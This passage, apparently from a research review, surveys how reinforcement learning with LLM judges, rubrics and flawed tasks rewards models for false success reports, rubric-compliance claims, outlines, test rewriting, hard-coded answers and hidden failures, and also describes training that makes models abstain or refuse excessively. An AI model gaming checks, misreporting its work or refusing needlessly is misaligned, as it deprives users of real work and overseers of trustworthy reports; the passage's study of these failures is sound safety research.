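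A second comparison, between false successes and honest failures, is more relevant to what training would do. Both leave the task undone, so a judge that recognised this would rate them about equally, giving an AUROC near 0.5. All 25 combinations of judge and prompt had AUROCs between 0.18 and 0.30, so the judge rated the honest failure as worse in roughly three pairs out of four. Three of the judges gave confident closing messages a completion score 0.27 to 0.36 higher, regardless of what had happened.

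In the refund example from the first section, four attempts succeeded, six falsely reported a refund and six admitted failure. Suppose a judge gives every confident message 0.9 and every admission 0.6. The average is about 0.79, so each false report is 0.11 above it and each admission is 0.19 below. The database check discouraged both equally, but this judge would reinforce the false reports.

Advani repeated the test on tasks in simulated personal apps, such as email, payments and music. These agents write no closing message, only a status of "success" or "fail", and the judges saw the sequence of calls the agents made. The best of three judges reached an AUROC of 0.54. This is weaker evidence against the judges than it seems, because the test compared false successes only with honest failures, and a perfect judge of completion would also score about 0.5. Claude Sonnet 4.5's score of 0.37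 is more worrying, and it fell to 0.27 when the prompt explained that calls which only read data can't complete a task that requires a change. Advani attributes this to judges taking long, complex sequences of calls as a sign of success.

Simple classifiers that count words and word pairs did better than the judges, with an AUROC of about 0.83 on customer-service tasks they hadn't seen and 0.95 on the app tasks, where they counted calls instead of words. If a person could check only 10% of the customer-service runs, letting the classifier choose them would catch 72% of the false successes, compared with 13% for the best judge. The classifiers had the advantage of training on labelled runs, which the judges did not. They also transferred poorly, with an AUROC below 0.7 when trained on airline tasks and tested on retail ones, or the reverse. Such a classifier would probably fail quickly as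 a reward, because a model could avoid the telltale phrases without doing any more work.

### What models learn from a judge

Judges sometimes reward crude behaviour. *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) describes a training run that collapsed until the model wrote only openers such as "Solution" or "Let's solve this problem step by step." The 72-billion-parameter judge kept rewarding them, even though its job was to compare each answer with a reference solution. This is reward hacking without deception, because the openers contain no claims.

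Wang, Shi and colleagues found a case that does involve false claims. One science task asked for a derivation of a Boltzmann distribution, a formula from statistical physics, under an extra constraint. The trained model wrote that it had presented the count, derived the final distribution and produced at least 7,000 words, and that its response met the rubric criteria. The judge gave it full marks, although the derivation was missing. A model trained by another method wrote out formulas for the same task and scored 0.648. The first model had never seen the rubric, so it made up the claim that it had met the criteria.

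After 600 steps of reinforcement learning, a keyword search flagged 75.2% of this model's answers for claims of this kind. The researchers then had the same judge regrade the flagged answers, with instructions to give no credit for bare claims and to quote the text that met each criterion. The model's average score fell from 0.830 to 0.404. The model may have picked up the habit from the examples it imitated before reinforcement learning, which a larger model had written under instructions to maximise the rubric score. A model prepared differently made such claims in 1.7% of its answers, and regrading barely changed its score.

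By that stage, in 41% of groups, all eight answers to a question received full marks, so a real derivation in those groups could no longer earn a higher rubric score than a claimed one.

In a separate run, the examples came from a model that had only been told to write a complete answer using the rubric, and the trained model learned to write outlines. Its response to a question about why solid-state drives don't need defragmentation included instructions to "provide a quantitative example" and "discuss the performance implications", and the judge gave it 30 points out of 30. By the last checkpoint, 42.6% of answers were outlines like this, and stricter grading lowered the average score from 0.677 to 0.362. An outline makes no false claim, but it earns credit for the same reason, because the judge gives points for mentioning content that the answer doesn't provide.

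Training with an ordinary judge doesn't reveal which of the judge's many preferences caused a change in the model. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) therefore deliberately added one. They rewarded a 4-billion-parameter model with a judge's ordinary score plus a bonus of 0.5 whenever its answer included self-praise. On instruction-following and health questions, the combined reward kept rising while the ordinary score stalled or fell. The model scored 42.8 on a health benchmark before training, 47.4 after training without the bonus and 36.1 after training with it.

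On the instruction-following tasks, self-praise rose sharply only around step 478, compared with step 116 for particular words rewarded by a bonus. Wang, Hao and colleagues traced the difference to the first 60 steps. The odds of self-praise were about half as high in good answers as in bad ones, so training for quality initially discouraged it. The favoured words were slightly more common in good answers and spread along with them. This pattern comes from six runs, and no hacking appeared in two further settings with other built-in preferences. Still, it suggests that the absence of hacking early in training is weak evidence that a judge is safe.

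### When the judge's score and the quality part ways

A rising score can reflect better answers, judge errors or both. To tell these apart, *Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) graded the same answers with two judges every 20 steps. GPT-4o-mini also supplied the training reward. Claude Sonnet 4.6, a stronger judge that costs 20 times as much, had no effect on training. On medical questions, both judges' scores rose at first. The stronger judge's score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while the training judge's score climbed to 72%. On science questions, the stronger judge's score fell 22 points from its peak within 600 steps.

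A judge that was merely lenient would raise every score by the same amount, so it couldn't make the two curves move in opposite directions. The stronger judge's mistakes might also change as the answers change, so Yang and colleagues treat its scores as a better estimate, not as the truth.

In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) used a stricter standard. At each checkpoint, they counted the criteria that the training judge had newly started to credit but that all three frontier models on a panel rejected. They did this for a weak training judge and a strong one.

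| Training judge | Field | Criteria wrongly credited before training | New credits the whole panel rejected, during training |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini (weak) | Medicine | 10.3% | Rose from 39% to 65% |
| GPT-4o-mini (weak) | Science | 19.8% | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B (strong) | Medicine | 4.8% | 15–21%, no upward trend |
| GPT-OSS-120B (strong) | Science | 5.5% | 19–28%, no upward trend |

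In medicine, the weak judge wrongly credited about one criterion in ten before training. By the end, about two thirds of its new credits were wrong. A judge's average accuracy on ordinary answers therefore does not reliably predict its accuracy on the answers a model learns to write for it.

The judges' errors fell into three groups of similar size: crediting an answer that covered only some parts of a criterion, inferring a point the answer never made, and accepting something on the right topic in place of the specific claim. The mix barely changed during training and was nearly the same for both judges, though the weak one made about seven times as many errors. The models wrote more answers of the kind these judges already misread, without needing to find exotic tricks.

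In most of these errors, the model does not lie. An answer that explains a drug's benefits but not its risks may be entirely true, even if the judge gives it credit for explaining both. Mahmoud and colleagues' results are strong evidence that training exploits judge errors, but they are weaker evidence about deception than the false claims of rubric compliance are.

### Rubrics that don't penalise false statements

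A judge that applied every criterion correctly could still reward false statements, because a rubric contains only what its writer thought of. It's easier to list what a good answer should contain than every way it could be wrong. Mahmoud and colleagues classified nearly 13,000 criteria and found that those rewarding the presence of something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a format, carried 90.2% of the weight. Only 8.6% went to criteria about verified correctness or things to avoid.

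They then compared the model's answers to medical questions before and after training with the strong judge. The panel of three models preferred the trained model on 85.8% of questions when using the rubric, but preferred the untrained model on 78.4% when judging overall quality without it. On a seven-point scale, completeness improved by 1.07 points, but factual correctness fell by 0.85 and conciseness by 2.91. Answers became longer and contained more claims, including more incorrect ones.

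The likely reason is that each additional claim might satisfy a criterion, while wrong claims usually aren't penalized. Mahmoud and colleagues call this a correlation because they didn't train on a rebalanced rubric. If they are right, training can lead a model to make more false statements without ever rewarding a statement for being false.

### Reviewers that other agents persuade

Developers and users also ask one agent to review another's work. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, described his experience with such reviews in Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* (April 2026). He mostly used Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6, often on long, difficult tasks that the agents carried out on their own. Reviewers gave a reasonable picture of simple work. On harder tasks, agents' write-ups sometimes convinced reviewers that unfinished work was complete, occasionally even when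 he had told the reviewer to look for the exact type of cheating involved. Agents that skipped work blamed time constraints that didn't exist, and reviewers often accepted these excuses. When an agent launched its own reviewer, the instructions it gave sometimes led to a softer review.

In one case, Greenblatt had a model merge the approaches of several parallel runs aimed at raising a score. One approach was blatantly cheating, which made its results look much better. The merging model didn't flag the cheating, but identified it as soon as he asked.

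This is one user's experience, without a controlled comparison, and he notes that his tasks are unusually hard to check. He guesses that poor rewards on such tasks during training caused the behaviour, but his account can't establish that. An experiment supports the part about persuasion. *Gaming the Judge* (2026) rewrote the written reasoning in 800 agent runs on web tasks and left every action and observation unchanged. This raised the judges' false-positive rates by up to 90%, and inventing signs of progress worked better than changing the style.

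### Giving the judge more to go on

Advani's judges did little better than chance even with the full record. Claude Sonnet 4.5's score rose from 0.576 to 0.640 without the closing message, and to 0.605 when it saw only the user's requests and the tool calls and results. Llama 3.3's score fell from 0.530 to 0.479 without the agent's text. *Gaming the Judge* suggests the likely problem is that a full record usually includes the agent's own account of its progress. Its researchers wrote the misleading accounts themselves, so the study shows that such accounts can fool a judge, but not that a policy learned to write them.

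Requiring evidence seems to help more. In Wang, Shi and colleagues' regrading, the new instructions alone lowered the score from 0.830 to 0.422, and adding a program that checked the quotations lowered it only to 0.404. But the regraded answers came from a model that had learned to write for the original judge. A model trained against the stricter judge might learn to write text that merely looks like evidence. Quotation also works only when the answer contains the work being judged, and a sentence quoted from a closing message doesn't show that a refund went through.

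A judge needs tools to check an agent's claims. It could look up a refund in the database, open the files an agent claims to have edited or rerun a calculation. This would resemble a state check, except that a model would decide what to check, and the agent's report might steer it away from the weak parts of its work. None of these studies trained a policy against a judge with tools, so the case for tools rests on how badly judges do without them.

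There is direct evidence from training that adversarial testing helps, though only against a narrow kind of attack. *AdvJudge-Zero* (2025) searches for short, natural-looking phrases that flip a judge's verdict and that a policy could plausibly produce by chance. With an ordinary judge, training collapsed, with the judge accepting wrong answers, in five of ten runs on one mathematics dataset and three of ten on another. No runs collapsed with a judge hardened against such phrases. It's unclear how well this would work for persuasive reports, which don't have a definite answer to check against as mathematics problems do.

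*Which Loopholes Get Found?* (2026) measures, before training begins, how often the judge accepts empty claims such as "C'est correct" under the same settings that training will use. Even a modest error rate can matter. If 4% of a model's answers make the same empty claim and the judge accepts it 10% of the time, the study's training setup would reward about one such answer per step.

A stronger judge reduces the problem most clearly, as Mahmoud and colleagues' table shows. On an external medical benchmark, the model trained with the weak judge lost a quarter of its gains after step 200, while the one trained with the strong judge kept improving. The strong judge also reduced the loss of overall quality from 2.26 points to 0.95 in medicine and from 1.65 to 0.31 in science. But it couldn't make up for what the rubric left out, and about a fifth of the new credits were still wrong.

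Other methods change the rubric instead. Yang and colleagues randomly dropped 30–50% of the criteria at each step, so that no single shortcut earned reward every time. Late in training, this raised the stronger judge's scores for their largest model by up to 7 points on science questions and 2 on medical ones. The model still learned to exploit the judge, but more slowly. With half the criteria dropped, its science score fell 16.4 points from its peak, compared with 21.5 without dropout. *RubricArmor* (2026) repairs defects in the rubric before training, and developers could combine this with either approach.

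Developers can also stop training before the damage grows. Mahmoud and colleagues had the model write answers with the rubric in its prompt, then measured how much less likely the model was to give those answers without the rubric. This gap shrank while real quality improved, and in all four runs it was smallest within 100 steps of the peak in the panel's score. With the weak judge, the training score was still rising at or near the end of training, so developers could not have used it to tell when to stop.

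## What do impossible and underspecified tasks teach?

In most of the cases so far, an agent could earn full marks by doing the work and reporting it truthfully, even if a bluff would have earned just as much. In some tasks it can't. For example, the answer key may be wrong, the tests may check for something the instructions never mention, or the agent may need a file that doesn't exist. If admitting failure also earns nothing, the agent can get a reward only through a lucky guess or a trick.

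### How a task becomes impossible

The flaws in many coding tasks come from the public repositories that supply them. The programmers who made the original fix also wrote the tests, which check for that fix, not every possible one. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) gives two examples. In one, a user wants a diagram tool to read Python's type hints. The tests import a function called `get_annotation`, a name the user never mentioned, so a working solution that uses any other name fails. In the other, the original fix repaired three bugs in one function, but the task describes only one of them. An agent that does what the description requires still fails the tests for the other two.

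In mathematics, the reference answer may be wrong. Limits on time or text can also make a sound task impossible to finish. FrontierMath is a benchmark of very hard mathematics problems. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* (2026), a model can use at most 1,000,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) per problem and must submit an answer once it reaches 660,000, whether or not it has found one. An agent's environment may also lack a file, permission or working connection the task needs. *Knowing When to Stop* (2026) calls this an impasse, because the task is sound but the agent can't finish it without outside help.

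### Errors in carefully checked sets

Developers rarely publish their training tasks, so the best evidence on how often tasks contain errors comes from benchmarks. Benchmarks are built to measure models rather than train them, and they are probably checked more than most training tasks.

Expert mathematicians write and vet the problems in FrontierMath, but Epoch AI reported in May 2026 on its *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* page that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of them. The next month, Epoch AI corrected 135 of the 350 problems and removed 12. Together these make up 42% of the set, though some may have had less serious errors.

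SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 tasks kept from 1,699 after three engineers reviewed each one. OpenAI later audited the 138 that its o3 model had not consistently solved in 64 attempts. At least six engineers examined each of these and found serious flaws in 59.4%, mostly tests that required one particular implementation (35.5%) or checked for functionality missing from the description (18.8%). This rate doesn't apply to the whole set, because OpenAI picked tasks that o3 often failed, but 16% of the benchmark would be flawed even if the other 362 tasks were all sound.

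OpenAI recommended a harder successor, SWE-bench Pro, and then withdrew the recommendation. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that investigator agents and a researcher judged 27.4% of the 731 public tasks broken, and that engineers judged 34.1% broken in a separate review. Not all of the broken tasks are impossible, since some have tests so lenient that incomplete work passes. The engineers named lenient tests as the main problem for 9.4% of the benchmark and other main problems for about a quarter of it.

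Models pass some of the broken tasks anyway. The best score on SWE-bench Pro is 80.3%, so the model that achieved it must have passed at least 56 broken tasks, even by the lower count. Lenient tests explain some of these passes, and memory may explain others. On SWE-bench Verified, GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one, the tests required a parameter that the task didn't mention, and the model recalled it in its reasoning from the software's release notes.

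Training sets probably contain at least as many flawed tasks as FrontierMath, which is better made than the median training environment, according to a guess in the essay *Simulated Users & Sad AIs* (July 2026). Developers can filter out some of these by requiring at least one success in a batch of attempts, as several of Barber and Denain's interviewees did. That removes tasks that no attempt passes, but it keeps a flawed task if a single attempt passes by luck or by cheating. *SpecGuard* (2026) avoids this problem by checking coding tasks before any agent attempts them, using the proof assistant Lean to certify when a task's description and tests can't both be satisfied.

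### A guess that pays one time in fifty

Because GRPO learns only from differences in score, an impossible task with a secure grader wastes computing time but doesn't teach dishonesty. A task starts to teach dishonesty when a guess sometimes passes.

Suppose "I can't do this" earns 0 and a guess earns 1 one time in fifty. In a group of sixteen attempts, eight guess and eight admit failure. About 85% of the time, every guess fails, so all sixteen attempts score 0 and the scores don't change the model. In most of the remaining groups, one guess passes and the average is 0.0625. The lucky guess is 0.9375 above the average, and the other fifteen attempts are each 0.0625 below it. Relative to the average, the guesses total +0.5 and the admissions total -0.5, so training favours guessing. No group can favour the admissions, because they never score above the average. Dividing by the spread of the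 rewards, as DeepSeek did, would make the push toward guessing about four times as strong here.

A success rate of one in fifty is not unusual, since some of Barber and Denain's interviewees accepted lower ones. On a sound task, rewarding such rare successes teaches the model to keep trying, which is what the developer wants. But a model that persisted and guessed the name of a function gets the same reward as one that persisted and found the solution. The model that guessed may also report that it fixed the issue, and the grader never reads that report.

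A small change to the rewards would reverse this incentive. Admission becomes the better choice if it earns more than 0.02, or if the penalty for a failed guess exceeds 0.02/0.98 (about 0.0204). But a credit of 0.05 for every admission would also teach the model to give up on sound tasks that it solves one time in fifty. To avoid this, the developer has to know which tasks are impossible and reward admissions only on those.

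### How training removes "I don't know"

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) proved in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that if a grader gives 1 for a right answer and 0 for anything else, abstaining is never the best response, whatever the model believes about the question. They examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine score answers as right or wrong and give no credit for "I don't know". The tenth gives partial credit, but its scale may still rank an abstention below a fair answer that contains made-up facts. They argue that models keep hallucinating because developers optimise them for such tests, but they didn't train a model to test this.

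In *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, Shi, Zhao and Song (2025) trained four models of 1.5 to 8 billion parameters on competition mathematics, with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise. The prompts told the models to reply "I don't know" if they didn't know. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct gave that reply to 30% of a set of unanswerable word problems before training and 8% afterwards. After training, the other three models gave it to 1% or fewer.

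The researchers then replaced a tenth of the training problems with unanswerable ones, which OpenAI's o3-mini made by altering real problems. In one original problem, one number is erased from a run of consecutive whole numbers starting from 1. The problem gives the average of the rest and asks for the missing number. The altered version leaves out where the run starts. A model with ordinary training assumed there were 18 numbers and answered 37, while a model trained on the mixture answered "I don't know". That was the only answer rewarded on altered problems, and it still earned nothing on answerable ones.

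After this training, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct declined 85% of the unanswerable word problems. It also declined 99% of a set of factual questions that nobody can answer, such as where all aliens are located. The smallest model declined only 4% of the word problems and changed little until 30% of its training problems were unanswerable.

Shi and colleagues conclude that the models learned to recognise the limits of their own knowledge. The experiment does not fully support this, because it rewarded models for noticing defects in questions. Admitting that a sound problem was too hard still earned 0, so models still had an incentive to guess. The study does show that developers can keep models admitting when a task can't be solved by including tasks known to be impossible.

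Planted tasks can contain errors too. Two of the researchers checked 300 of o3-mini's alterations and judged about 13% unsuccessful, so training may sometimes have rewarded "I don't know" on a problem that had an answer.

The mixture also lowered accuracy on problems that do have answers. With a tenth of the problems altered, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct fell from 90% to 85% on grade-school mathematics and from 57% to 50% on 40 competition problems. With half of them altered, the average accuracy of a related model, Qwen2.5-7B, fell from about 55% to 45%. These figures count unnecessary refusals as wrong answers, so they don't show how much of the loss came from excessive caution.

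### Paying for abstention

Developers usually don't know which tasks are beyond a model, so other researchers set the reward according to the risk of being wrong. Kalai and colleagues propose choosing a confidence threshold t and stating it in the prompt. A right answer earns 1, "I don't know" earns 0 and a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t). A model with a chance p of being right then expects

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

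from answering, which is above 0 exactly when p is greater than t. With t at 0.9, a mistake costs 9 points, and the guesser who succeeds one time in fifty expects to lose about 8.8.

Training with such rewards can make a model too cautious. *KARL* (2026) explains how, using a reward of 1 for a right answer, 0 for an abstention and −1 for a wrong answer. Suppose a group of eight contains six wrong answers and two abstentions. The average reward is −0.75, so each abstention scores 0.75 above average and each wrong answer 0.25 below. Many groups look like this early in training, when the model still gets most questions wrong. Abstention can then spread until the model abstains on everything and stops learning, as the maze network did when it always took the safe square. *KARL* also found that a plain right-or-wrong reward eliminated abstention.

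*Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) shows that the useful range of rewards for abstaining can be narrow. The study trained two small models on multiple-choice medical questions and varied that reward. One model never abstained at a reward of −0.5, abstained on 7% of questions at −0.25, and abstained on every question at 0.3. At 0.3, the other model abstained on 41% and cut its wrong answers from 32.5% to 10.3%, but its right answers may have fallen by as much as 19 percentage points. Bottman and Oblomkov found a similar limit on the reward for the honest verdict, above which their models reported bugs in sound code.

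Some methods adjust the reward to the difficulty of each question. If a correct answer gets 1, abstaining 0 and a wrong answer −1, the expected reward for an attempt is 2p − 1, where p is the chance of answering correctly, so abstaining is better when p is below 50%. *TIAR* (2026) replaces the 0 with 1 − 2p, using the model's success rate within the group to estimate p. The break-even point stays at 50%, but the difference in expected reward between abstaining and attempting doubles. *To Answer or to Abstain* (2026) sets the reward for refusing at 1 minus the estimated chance of success, then lowers it if the model refuses more often than the estimates justify.

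*Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* (2026) treats the collapse as a problem with abstention itself and presents it as a caveat to Kalai and colleagues' proposal. It favours a repair close to a method in which the model always answers and states its confidence. The reward combines correctness with a score for how well the stated confidence matches the outcome, so the model can express doubt while still attempting the task.

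All these methods were developed for questions with a single short answer. An agent that abandons a software project after three hours may have done useful work, and a grader would have to judge whether stopping was reasonable. These methods also need the model to abstain occasionally before training starts. In the medical study's companion experiment on open-ended questions, rewarding abstention did little because the model almost never said "I don't know", so there were almost no abstentions to reinforce.

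### No user to go back to

*Simulated Users & Sad AIs* offers an explanation of why agents on long tasks keep cheating even though developers are closing the loopholes in their graders. Its author calls the explanation speculative.

A human programmer who has tried every legitimate way they know to fix a bug would go back to whoever assigned the work. An agent in training may have nobody to go back to, because the developer neither simulated a user nor wrote a reward for such a message. Reporting that it is stuck is then never rewarded. If persisting sometimes is, the arithmetic above implies that over many tasks the agent learns never to stop.

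A developer might add tasks that reward the agent for admitting that it can't do them. For instance, the user could ask for a bug fix in a repository that doesn't exist, and the grader could reward the agent for saying so. But an agent discovers a missing repository almost at once. If training includes no tasks that turn out to be impossible only after, say, ten million tokens of work, the model can learn that admitting failure is rewarded only early in a task. Even a model that at first admitted failure on long tasks too would lose the habit, because long tasks never reward it. If this is right, agents should admit failure less often the longer they have worked, even when the obstacle is equally clear.

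The essay's third step is that many companies build environments, and they may reward different behaviour. One may reward an agent for asking a question, while another rewards it for making a sensible assumption and carrying on. If the rules conflict, no single way of dealing with users earns reward in every environment. A model then does best by recognising whose environment it is in, and next best by ignoring the user and continuing the task. The author compares this to training on human ratings, where disagreement among raters may have taught models to give vague answers that nobody disliked much.

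This third step is the least certain. The author has no direct evidence that simulated users are sloppy or inconsistent, and infers it mainly from the number of vendors. The author also notes that some people say models lie to them constantly, while others never notice it. This could be because their work resembles different training environments, but the first group might also set harder tasks or check the results more carefully. The author bets that a team of four to ten people could find the cause within a month or two if they had a representative 10–20% of a company's environments.

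Agents' tendency to hide failures from users is well documented. For example, *Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?* (2025) found that agents often hid failed downloads. But it tested already-trained models, so it can't show which training tasks, if any, caused the behaviour.

### Desperation at the edge of ability

The essay's last mechanism could operate even if no grader rewarded a trick. Developers prefer tasks that a model usually fails, so a model in training spends much of its time failing. The author suggests that this produces an internal state resembling desperation, which makes the model more likely to take shortcuts. When the model eventually succeeds honestly, training reinforces everything that contributed to the success, possibly including that state.

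Anthropic's research on emotion concepts supports the first part. Its researchers found patterns of activity inside a Claude model that correspond to particular emotions, though this doesn't imply that the model feels them. The Decoder describes a test in which the model had to write a function that sums a list of numbers within an unrealistically short time. The "desperate" pattern grew steadily stronger after failed attempts. Anthropic says its experiments suggest that models would write less "hacky code" if developers strengthened the representation of calm or taught models not to associate failing tests with desperation.

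For the second part, the essay relies on *Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels*. Researchers had a model solve Python problems with a prompt saying it was acceptable to write special cases for incorrect tests. They discarded every solution that contained such special cases and trained a model on the rest, without the prompt. The trained model still cheated far more often than it had before training, so examples that contain no cheating can pass on a tendency to cheat. But the examples came from a model that had permission to cheat, not from one struggling with a hard task. It is still conjecture that reinforcement on hard tasks strengthens desperation, and that this leads to cheating later.

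One commenter objected that trying unusual methods is what an intelligent agent should do when ordinary ones fail. On that view, the problem is how far the model will go rather than its desperation. Another replied that it is often better to tell the user what has failed, explain the risks of the remaining options and ask whether to continue. An agent will learn to do that only if training rewards it.

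### When the right answer is to change nothing

*Coding Agents Don't Know When to Act* (Gloaguen, Mündler and colleagues, 2026) tested a related case with FixedBench, a benchmark of 200 SWE-bench Verified tasks in which the correct fix is already in place. The agent gets the old bug report and should leave the code alone, though it may edit tests and documentation. Five models, running in four agent programs, made unnecessary changes in 35–65% of cases.

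The researchers then varied the instructions for two of the models. They also ran two of the instruction versions on 150 tasks where an earlier agent had left an incorrect fix, so leaving the code alone was the wrong choice.

| Instruction | Correct code left alone, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Correct code left alone, GPT-5.4 mini | Faulty code left alone, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Faulty code left alone, GPT-5.4 mini |
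|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bug report only | 65.0% | 60.5% | 70.7% | 77.3% |
| Edit the code to address the report | 56.5% | 36.5% | not tested | not tested |
| Reproduce the bug, then fix it | 65.5% | 47.5% | not tested | not tested |
| Reproduce the bug, then fix it or report that it is gone | 80.5% | 88.5% | 81.3% | 93.6% |

Whether the agents changed the code did not depend only on noticing that the bug was gone. Claude Sonnet 4.6 noticed this in about 80% of runs under both of the last two instructions, but it left the code alone 15 percentage points more often when the instruction listed that as an acceptable result. Giving GPT-5.4 mini more time to reason made no significant difference.

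Gloaguen and colleagues call this an action bias and suggest that it comes from reinforcement learning on tasks that nearly always require a change. *Knowing When to Stop* similarly says that agents keep going when they are stuck because they were trained to complete tasks. Neither study tested its explanation by training a model.

The results on faulty code also complicate the idea that the agents are biased toward action. When given only the bug report, they left faulty code alone even more often than correct code, so they were poor at telling the two apart, whatever their inclination to act. Telling them that inaction could count as success made them leave both kinds of code alone more often. Training could have the same effect if a developer rewarded agents for reporting that there was nothing to fix and didn't check whether that was true.

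## Must a model already bluff before training can reinforce it?

GRPO compares answers the model has written, so it can't reinforce a bluff until the model produces one. The same limit applies to honest behaviour, as the attempts to reward "I don't know" showed.

Let q be the probability that a single attempt contains a particular bluff. If attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of n attempts contains it is

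1 − (1 − q)<sup>n</sup>

If each attempt has a 1% chance of containing the bluff (q = 1%), a group of eight attempts at one prompt has a 7.7% chance of containing it at least once. A run of 100,000 attempts should contain it about a thousand times.

| Chance per attempt (q) | At least once in 8 attempts | At least once in 100,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 57% | over 99.99% |
| 1% | 7.7% | over 99.99% |
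| 1 in 5,000 | 0.16% | over 99.99% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.008% | 63% |
| 1 in a million | 0.0008% | 9.5% |

In a training run on the scale of DeepSeek's, with about 5.3 million attempts, a bluff that occurs on average once per million attempts would have a 99.5% chance of appearing at least once. Testing a model beforehand can't rule out behaviour this rare. Anthropic's helpful-only model never edited its own reward code in 100,000 trials, but a model with a true rate of 3 in 100,000 would still make no edits in 5% of such tests. At that rate, a run of DeepSeek's size would contain about 160 edits.

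The formula covers only whether a bluff appears. Training reinforces the bluff only if it also scores above its group's average. Whether it does depends on the payoffs and on how often honest attempts succeed. The value of q also varies between prompts and changes as the model trains.

### A test bed where hacking rarely took off

EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* describes a set of about 750 coding problems with 26 types of exploit. Each type has its own flawed grader, and a secure grader checks whether the code works. The easiest exploit is to insert a particular string as a comment. In a harder one, the submitted code alters the inputs the grader uses to compute the expected answers. The problem descriptions contain hints about the exploits, disguised as specifications, logs or error messages.

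The researchers trained Qwen 3 models, mainly with 8 and 14 billion parameters, and varied the number of turns, the mix of exploits and the training settings. The models were very slow to learn to hack, if they learned at all. In one run, many of the apparent hacks were honest attempts with bugs that passed because the grader ran too few tests. Hacking rose sharply only when the prompt told the models to look for exploits, a setup the researchers considered too unlike real training to be useful.

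They then fine-tuned models on 371 examples covering 13 exploit types and tested them on 13 other types. When told to look for exploits, Qwen 3 32B and OpenAI's GPT-OSS 20B each succeeded about 35% of the time. Without that instruction, GPT-OSS exploited about 25% of the problems and Qwen fewer than 5%. The two models could find exploits about equally well, so the difference was in how readily they tried. The researchers suspect that Qwen's lower tendency to try exploits explains its slow learning under reinforcement, but they had not yet shown that GPT-OSS learned faster.

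In a follow-up, EleutherAI tracked GPT-OSS 20B while fine-tuning it on exploits. After one step, the model produced two exploits in about 10,000 attempts. By the last checkpoint, it exploited 61% of the time. The early exploits looked accidental. At step 15, the reasoning for 62.5% of 56 exploits contained no word such as "cheat" or "bypass", compared with 16.7% of 192 exploits at step 44. A model may therefore find its first exploit without planning to cheat. However, this model learned to exploit by imitation, and one that learns by reinforcement may go through different stages.

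### Does a higher starting rate mean faster hacking?

Prime Intellect's *Systematic Reward Hacking and Prime Sprints* (2026) used a hack that a program can detect without error to study rare behaviour directly. Llama 3.2 1B, a small model, wrote stories about an ancient forest and earned extra reward for using a word that was not in the prompt. The researchers ran a separate experiment for each such word.

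| Rewarded word | Stories containing it before training | Steps until half the stories contained it |
|---|---|---|
| Whisper | 83.59% | 0 |
| Forgotten | 7.81% | 11 |
| Midnight | 1.56% | 18 |
| Ocean | 0.47% | 44 |
| Copper | 0.31% | 45 |
| Tuesday | 0.16% | over 100 (47.7% at step 100) |

The experiment shows that a short run can amplify a one-in-640 behaviour, but it didn't test one that occurs once in ten million attempts. The data therefore support a narrower claim than Prime Intellect's conclusion that no level of rarity is safe and that rarity only slows hacking. Every starting rate is a multiple of 1/640, so the rate for "Tuesday" may rest on a single story. At that rate, a 100-step run with 128 stories per step would produce about 20 stories with "Tuesday" even if training had no effect.

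When a trick can fail, how often it succeeds matters more than how often a model tries it. In *When Reward Hacking Rebounds*, Wu and Tang (2026) let two small models rewrite the function that tested their code. Both tried to cheat this way from the first training step, but their own solutions couldn't pass the tests they wrote. After about ten steps, they mostly went back to solving the problems, with little success. From about step 25, they replaced the tests with print statements that could never fail, and hacking took over. When the researchers mixed in easier problems, one of the models kept solving them honestly and never returned to hacking.

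The largest set of measurements comes from *SimHack* (Deng, Bie and Ponomareva, 2026), which recorded 325 training runs on programming problems with exploitable graders. It defined the onset of hacking as the first step at which at least half of the attempts were hacks. A model with a higher starting rate sometimes reached onset later than one with a lower rate, and repeated runs with identical settings also differed. Taking more samples per prompt could make onset earlier, consistent with the formula. Putting the easy problems first could also make it earlier, perhaps because the hard problems then came together late in training, when few honest solutions could compete with the hacks.

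Training sometimes spread a flaw that was less common than others at the start. In one environment, the model could pass by satisfying only the examples shown in the prompt. At first, ordinary wrong solutions that happened to pass were fairly common and openly hard-coded answers were much rarer, but the hard-coded answers eventually dominated.

Deng and colleagues also fitted a simulator that estimates how hacking on one problem affects the others. The strongest estimated effect came from a problem about counting the ways to colour a grid. In one attempt, the model returned stored answers for three grid sizes and 0 for all others. If hacks spread between problems like this, a bluff needs to appear only on the problems where it is easiest to write for training to reinforce it. The average q over all prompts could then understate a run's risk.

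### Cheating inherited from an earlier model

Developers often prepare a model for reinforcement learning by having it imitate a stronger model's answers, which can introduce it to cheating. For their number puzzle, Khalifa and colleagues collected about 16,000 solutions from OpenAI's o4-mini and kept the 15,599 that passed the puzzle's own check. Some of these passed only because o4-mini, unable to find a solution, had cheated, for example by making the check always return "True". These cheats made up about 1.2% of the data, or fewer than 200 examples.

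The researchers trained the six models that had not learned to cheat through reinforcement learning alone to imitate this data, but the models still almost never cheated. Reinforcement learning then raised the cheating rates of Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-8B to 80–90%, and Qwen2.5-7B cheated on 96% of problems in the final evaluation. Llama-3.1-8B's rate stayed near zero, and two smaller models stayed below 20%.

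Two further experiments link the effect to the cheating examples. When the researchers removed those examples and repeated the training, Qwen2.5-7B hardly cheated and solved about 78% of the puzzles. They also trained three small models on sets of 2,000 examples, of which 5%, 10% or 20% were cheats. The models that saw 5% were the slowest to start cheating.

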